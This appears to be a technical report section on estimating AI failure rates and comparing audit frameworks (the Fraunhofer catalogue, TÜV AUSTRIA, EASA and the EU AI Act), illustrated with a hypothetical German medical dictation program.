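Testers can use random samples from real use to estimate the total probability of failure types they have not yet seen. A type of failure that occurs in exactly one of n tests would have been new to a tester who had run only the other n − 1. The share of tests with such a failure is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new type. If 12 types of failure each occurred once in 3,000 tests, the estimate is 12/3,000, or 0.4%.

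*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of unknown unknowns that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. To check the bound, the researchers repeatedly drew 3,000 sessions at random from 4,961 recorded coding sessions. They knew the failures in the whole collection, so they could compare the bound with the true value each time.

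The 0.4% total could be one fairly common failure or hundreds of very rare ones, and they could be harmless or fatal. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses part of this problem by bounding the probability of the most common unseen type. This bound has to be looser than the one from the rule of three, which applies to a single type of failure chosen in advance, because among hundreds of possible types, a few fairly common ones may well be missing from a sample by chance.

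Both calculations also require test data from the same conditions as later use. If the developers collected all their recordings before hospitals began using a new telephone system, they can't calculate how its distortions will affect the program. They should still reserve part of their budget for random samples from real use, because tests of known slices can't uncover a situation missing from the list.

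### Tests that share a cause

The rule of three also assumes independent tests, and this assumption often fails without anyone noticing. Suppose the 30,000 clean recordings come from 30 clinics, with 1,000 from each. If the program fails only with a certain make of microphone, and every clinic uses a single make, the developers have run only 30 independent tests. They can say only that fewer than about 10% of clinics have a microphone that causes failures.

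Usually the dependence is weaker. A standard correction for samples that come in groups gives the effective number of tests:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Here m is the size of each group, and r is the correlation between the results of two tests in the same group. With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the 30,000 recordings count as roughly 2,700 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If no test has failed, the developers can't calculate r from the results and have to estimate it from similar data. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed in one day came from a single power cut, so they are much weaker evidence about other power cuts than 7,000 independent cases would be.

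The same problem affects safeguards. Suppose a network fails in 10% of difficult cases and a monitor misses 20% of them. If these failures are independent, both occur together in 2% of difficult cases. *R-BED* points out that, without evidence of independence, the true figure could be anywhere between 0 and 10%. It would be 10% if the monitor missed every case that the network got wrong, which is plausible if both learned from the same recordings. As Lohn explains, engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts only if those parts fail independently.

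### What monitoring after release adds

After release, a system receives far more inputs than any test contains, and they come from real use. Monitoring can therefore measure how often known situations occur and reveal situations that nobody listed. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among incoming queries, which would show a growing risk before the first failure. A forecast that developers keep updating would also depend less on whether the original test set resembled later use.

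A maker can begin with a limited release and use the rule of three to decide how large it should be. If the dictation program fails in at least 1 letter out of 10,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in the first 30,000 letters. A group of hospitals that dictates 500 letters a day would reach that number in two months. Lohn notes that companies have introduced self-driving cars this way, in limited numbers and places, but that the approach is less useful for nuclear power plants, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

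The upper bound also depends on whether doctors notice the failures. If they notice and report only one invented sentence in five, 30,000 letters with no reported failures count as only 6,000 tests, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The hospital could estimate the share that doctors miss by having someone compare a sample of signed letters with the recordings. That sample should include many letters with long pauses.

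Monitoring also exposes real patients or passengers to risk while the maker gathers evidence, and each software update makes some of that evidence out of date. When retesting each new version, the maker can include the recordings that caused earlier failures, to check whether an old fault has returned before the update reaches every hospital. Results on these recordings can't show how often the new version fails in normal use, because the maker chose them for their failures.

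## What audit catalogues, aviation guidance and the EU AI Act require

Statistics can show how often a system fails, but not which tests its maker has to run or which results are good enough. The Fraunhofer catalogue and the TÜV AUSTRIA white paper answer these questions for voluntary audits. EASA's *Concept Paper*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, prepares aviation companies for future rules on machine learning. It offers a first set of usable objectives but no definitive guidance, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. Of the four documents compared here, only the EU's AI Act is law.

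EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, on how companies could meet its objectives. Three contractors (Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) wrote the final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The report expresses their views and not necessarily the agency's.

### Who defines the domain

In all four documents, the maker defines what the system is for, and an auditor or authority can challenge that definition. The documents differ in how much the maker has to specify.

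Poretschkin and colleagues require a detailed description of the domain, with examples, which should separate it from similar domains that the assessment doesn't cover. The maker of the dictation program would have to state, for instance, that it transcribes one doctor dictating and not a conversation between doctor and patient. The maker also has to list the expected disturbances and estimate how often and how strongly each will occur.

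Schweighofer and colleagues' definition includes frequencies, because it contains a rule for drawing independent test cases. EASA likewise defines an operational design domain by the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and takes correlations between parameters into account. If doctors who dictate from cars have both more noise and worse phone connections, the maker can't treat noise and connection quality as independent.

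This works best for systems with a few measurable inputs, such as altitude and speed. The MLEAP report notes that with data such as images, developers often can't identify all the relevant features beforehand, and sometimes can't even afterwards. The same is true of speech. A maker can state a range for background noise but can't list in advance every English term that German doctors will use.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data for a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete in view of the system's intended purpose. The provider specifies that purpose.

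### Whether rare cases need tests of their own

The Fraunhofer catalogue divides reliability into separate risk areas, each with its own criteria and tests. The first covers standard cases, for which the maker tests the system on data not used in training and shows that the test data cover the domain. Where possible, real-world tests should include every combination of relevant features. The catalogue's example is a machine that sorts apples by colour, variety and size. Five colours, ten varieties and four sizes would give 200 combinations.

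The simplest coverage measure in the catalogue divides the domain into a grid and checks whether every cell contains data. This is a weak test, since a single recording fills a cell. It also quickly becomes impractical, because ten features with three levels each give 59,049 cells. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore accept a well-argued selection of the most important cases if complete coverage is impossible.

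The second risk area, robustness, covers disturbances within the domain. The maker sets a target for each type of disturbance and shows in a test that the system meets it. The test has to vary the disturbance more than training did. A network trained and tested only on images rotated by 90 degrees may look robust and still fail at 45 degrees. For the same reason, the dictation program's test set should contain traffic noise from streets absent from its training data.

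The catalogue is less strict about corner cases, which here include legitimate inputs too rare to appear in a random sample. The maker only has to document that it tried to find them. The catalogue sets no minimum number of corner cases and no separate target for them, so a maker could find a serious weakness that none of the required scores reflects. The general requirement to record weaknesses and corrective measures helps, but only if the assessors read that part of the file closely.

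Schweighofer and colleagues base their audit on a statistical test with independent samples from the domain, which contain rare cases only as often as they occur in use. An auditor can still examine rare cases separately, because the white paper requires minimum performance for every measurable functional property of a model. But someone has to decide that accuracy on English terms in noise is such a property.

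EASA's objectives distinguish stability under small changes to ordinary inputs from robustness in adverse conditions, including rare inputs. According to EASA, developers have to verify both on the trained model and again on the version that will run in the aircraft, because converting a model for different hardware can change its behaviour. In this report, in-domain robustness includes EASA's stability and the part of EASA's robustness that concerns inputs inside the domain.

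### Coverage against random sampling

The documents differ on what makes a good test set. A random sample from the domain gives a valid estimate of average performance but contains few rare cases. Deliberately covering every kind of case provides enough rare ones, but the average result then doesn't reflect performance in normal use.

Suppose the dictation program accepts letters by phone. Noise affects 2% of the calls and English terms occur in 10%, independently of each other. A call fails if its transcript contains an error that changes the medical meaning. The table compares two test sets of 2,000 calls each, with invented failure rates.

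| Type of call | Share in use | Failure rate | Calls in random set | Calls in coverage set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, German only | 88.2% | 1% | 1,764 | 500 |
| Quiet, with English terms | 9.8% | 3% | 196 | 500 |
| Noisy, German only | 1.8% | 5% | 36 | 500 |
| Noisy, with English terms | 0.2% | 20% | 4 | 500 |
| Expected failure rate of the whole set | | | **1.3%** | **7.25%** |

The random set gives the hospital the right figure for planning, about 13 failures in 1,000 calls. But it contains only four noisy calls with English terms, and there is a 41% chance that the program gets all four right. The program should fail on about 100 such calls in the coverage set, too many to overlook, but the set's average failure rate of 7.25% is more than five times the rate in normal use.

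If the rules allowed at most 2% failures overall and 10% in any one type of call, the program would meet the first requirement and fail the second. An auditor with only the random set would probably not have enough evidence to check the second requirement.

EASA asks for a data set to be both complete, so that it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative, with frequencies similar to those in use. These demands conflict in any data set of limited size. The contractors' report for EASA calls the trade-off necessary, because developers have to add extra examples of rare cases for a model to learn them. It says developers should document and justify the balance they chose.

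They also tested existing tools for assessing completeness and representativeness. None measured either property directly, and all required expert interpretation. An attempt to use numerical representations of speech gave no useful results. According to the report, such methods cover classification systems reasonably well but transcription systems much less well.

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) lists the coverage and uniformity of data sets as separate qualities in its guideline on managing the quality of machine learning. Coverage means having enough data for each kind of case, while uniformity means that each kind occurs about as often as in real use. Developers can then decide which matters more for a given purpose. They need coverage to avoid a particular danger and uniformity to get good average performance. This is clearer than requiring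 a single data set to have both properties.

An auditor can meet both demands in testing by drawing calls at random within each type and weighting the results by each type's share of calls in use. The selection remains independent, as Schweighofer and colleagues require.

Audit guidance differs on artificial data. The Fraunhofer catalogue allows makers to fill gaps by altering existing examples if they justify the method. But a test on independent samples from the domain needs real calls, and the TÜV AUSTRIA auditors list simulated operating conditions as a typical mistake. For noise, a reasonable compromise is to use artificial mixtures to look for weaknesses and to base any promised error rate on real recordings.

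### What score is enough

None of the four documents gives a general pass mark. Because 95% accuracy could be excellent for one task and dangerous for another, each document leaves the required level to a judgement about risk.

Poretschkin and colleagues first require the maker to classify the damage that wrong outputs could cause. The level is high if an error could injure someone or cause major financial damage, and medium if it could cause at most moderate financial damage. They include no low level for reliability in the catalogue, reasoning that a system whose errors did no harm could be replaced with a program that produces random outputs. The classification ignores any later correction by a person, so the maker of the dictation program couldn't argue for a lower level on the grounds that doctors read the letters before signing them.

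The maker then sets target values for several measures, so that the developers don't tune the system to a single one. The maker justifies each target by the importance of the task. A system that misses a target doesn't automatically fail the assessment, but the maker has to document the deviation, and the overall assessment can take the remaining risk into account.

Schweighofer and colleagues also derive minimum performance from risk. One way to do this is to work backwards from the harm that can be tolerated. Suppose a hospital tolerates one uncorrected dangerous error in 10,000 letters, and doctors notice 80% of such errors before signing. The program may then make up to five such errors in 10,000 letters. If the doctors notice only half, it may make up to two. The calculation depends on the share of errors that doctors miss, which few hospitals will know.

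The MLEAP project set numerical targets for its own examples. For a system that transcribes spoken instructions from air traffic controllers, the target was a word error rate (WER) of 10% regardless of background noise, speed of speech and accent, with several accents in the data, including French and Chinese. This was a research goal, not a limit that EASA imposes on manufacturers.

The word "regardless" makes the target much stricter than an average of 10%, which could hide poor results for one accent. The researchers tested for such differences by changing the speed of recordings and comparing the effect across three accents.

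Even so, a recogniser that writes "right" instead of "left" in a ten-word instruction just meets the target. EASA's contractors similarly point out that whether a system with 95% accuracy is acceptable depends on how its errors are distributed.

Whether a recogniser reaches the target also depends on which recordings represent the domain. In *Applying Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition to Air Traffic Control*, van Doorn fine-tuned Whisper on air traffic speech. The resulting model had a WER of 1.17% on ATCOSIM, a collection of recordings from simulations, and 13.5% on ATCO2, which contains real radio traffic. It would easily reach the target on ATCOSIM but miss it on ATCO2, and a domain definition that mentions only "air traffic control speech" would permit either test.

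### When the system cannot cope

The catalogue's third risk area concerns inputs outside the domain that could cause serious harm. For each kind, the maker has to provide a way of detecting it and a response, and record both in a table. For the dictation program, the table might look like this:

| Input | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in an unsupported language | A language detector checks the first ten seconds | The program stops and returns the recording to the doctor |
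| Signal-to-noise ratio below 5 decibels | The program measures the noise | It asks the doctor to move or dictate again |
| Microphone switched off | A speech detector finds no voice | It writes nothing and notifies the doctor |

Poretschkin and colleagues also require limits for how often the detector may fail and how long it may take. A one-minute check may be fine for a letter that somebody will read that afternoon, but it is too slow if text appears on screen as the doctor speaks.

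The limits should include false alarms. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is in an unsupported language, and the detector catches 95% of these but also rejects 1% of the German letters. Out of 100,000 letters, it stops 95 unsupported ones and 999 German ones. About nine in ten warnings are false, so doctors will soon learn to dismiss them.

Developers cannot list every foreign input in advance. If the detector must also work on kinds of input that were not considered in its design, the catalogue describes an extrapolation test. The developers divide their data into structurally different parts, treat one part as out-of-domain, retrain the system on the rest and check whether the detector flags the excluded part. For example, the makers of the dictation program could leave out all surgical reports. If the detector flagged them, that would be some evidence that it reacts to unfamiliar material in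 general, but not proof that it will detect Portuguese.

A further risk area covers the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. The catalogue doesn't always require this estimate, but a maker who omits it has to explain why. One measure of the estimate's quality is the expected calibration error, which shows, for example, whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

A good overall result can hide a bad one for a particular group. In an invented example, the dictation program writes 1,000 words, each with 90% confidence. It gets 837 of the 900 German words right (93%), but only 63 of the 100 English terms. In total, 900 words are right, so the confidence looks perfect. Yet a doctor who relied on it would miss errors in more than a third of the English terms. The catalogue therefore suggests naming the features across which the confidence estimate should stay equally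 good and testing each of them. Its own example is a person detector that is too confident about people in bright clothes.

Where several safeguards complement each other, the maker also has to show that the risk of them failing together is manageable.

For inputs inside the domain, the catalogue's robustness area adds continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs. If the system works in an open environment, where new situations keep arising, the maker needs a process for checking the quality of new inputs and using the findings to improve the system. Schweighofer and colleagues likewise examine how a company monitors its system after release. In aviation, EASA's contractors say that developers should analyse the errors that remain after training and identify the weaknesses that monitoring in the surrounding system can handle. Developers can then design the fallback for errors they know the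 model makes.

### Turning legal wording into tests

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Permitted solutions include backup or fail-safe plans. The provider must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

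In principle, this covers noisy calls and doctors who mix languages. But the article sets no error rate and doesn't require a separate test for rare cases. A provider could state the average WER correctly without telling a hospital how well the system recognises English terms in noise.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the details. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements. In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues reported that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on these standards and that no detailed scheme for assessing conformity existed. The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue is an attempt to translate the Act's obligations into testable criteria in the meantime. TÜV AUSTRIA sells such audits, so it has an interest in showing that the law is testable.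 Its certificate doesn't create the same legal presumption as a recognised standard.

An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 covers AI robustness over the lifecycle and distinguishes accidental corruption of inputs from deliberate attacks. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and its first part contains a general workflow. Neither provides a pass mark that would suit every application.

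EASA's contractors compared three kinds of method for this purpose. Statistical methods, which calculate error rates on test data, are the most straightforward, but preparing suitable data takes a lot of work, and no test set can contain every possible input. Empirical methods, such as field trials and expert judgement of the outputs, are the most practical but give less certainty. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range.

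One formal method, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one step in a network computes 2x − y, and the network's answer changes only if the result falls below 1. If noise can move x anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2 and y anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the result must lie between 1.3 and 1.9, so noise of that size can't change the answer. The calculation ignores connections between x and y, so the range may include results that can't occur. The method can then fail to confirm that a stable network is stable.

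Such proofs mostly cover small changes to individual inputs, and few tools can handle large networks. Numalis, one of the contractors, sells software for abstract interpretation, but the report acknowledges these limits and recommends combining methods. For the dictation program, a proof could at best show that faint hiss doesn't change the transcript of a particular recording. It wouldn't help with an English term missing from the training data, because a recording of that term isn't a slightly altered version of any recording the developers have.

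The contractors also looked at which parts of a recording a speech recogniser relied on for each word. In one transcript, it wrote "and" where the speaker had said "I", and the wrong word depended on more of the recording than expected. This might help monitoring software flag doubtful words, although a single example is weak evidence.

### An audit of the dictation program

The four documents would lead to rather different tests of the same program. EASA doesn't regulate hospitals, so its row shows what would follow if a hospital adopted its approach. The AI Act's row applies only if the program counts as high-risk. Ordinary dictation software probably doesn't, but it might if it were part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

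| Document | English terms in German letters | Noisy calls |
|---|---|---|
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Common terms belong to the standard cases; for very rare ones, a documented search is enough | A test and a target for each type of noise, with different targets for different levels if justified |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | Tested as often as doctors use them, with a separate minimum if the risk justifies one | The same, on independently sampled calls |
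| EASA | Data that cover the terms and also reflect how often they occur | Stability under slight noise and robustness in rare, difficult conditions |
| AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, stated in the instructions | Resilience to errors and faults in the environment |

Noise fits these schemes better than vocabulary because a maker can set targets for it in decibels. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, the rarest English terms could go unscored. A hospital that commissions an audit should therefore ask for a separate error rate for English terms, with its own minimum standard, whichever document the auditor uses.

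To measure that rate, the auditor needs enough calls with English terms in noise. If such calls make up 0.2% of the total, finding 500 of them would take about 250,000 randomly chosen calls. Software can easily pick out the noisy calls, but searching the program's transcripts for English terms would miss every call in which the program had turned "Follow-up" into "voll ab". The sample would then consist mainly of successes, and the measured error rate would be far too low.

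The auditor could search the signed letters instead, because doctors will have corrected many of the mistakes. This finds more of the failures, but not those the doctors overlooked. To estimate how many they overlooked, someone who knows the field has to listen to a random sample of noisy calls without seeing either text and write down the terms. The auditor can then add the calls that the search missed to the test set and report roughly what share of terms it missed.
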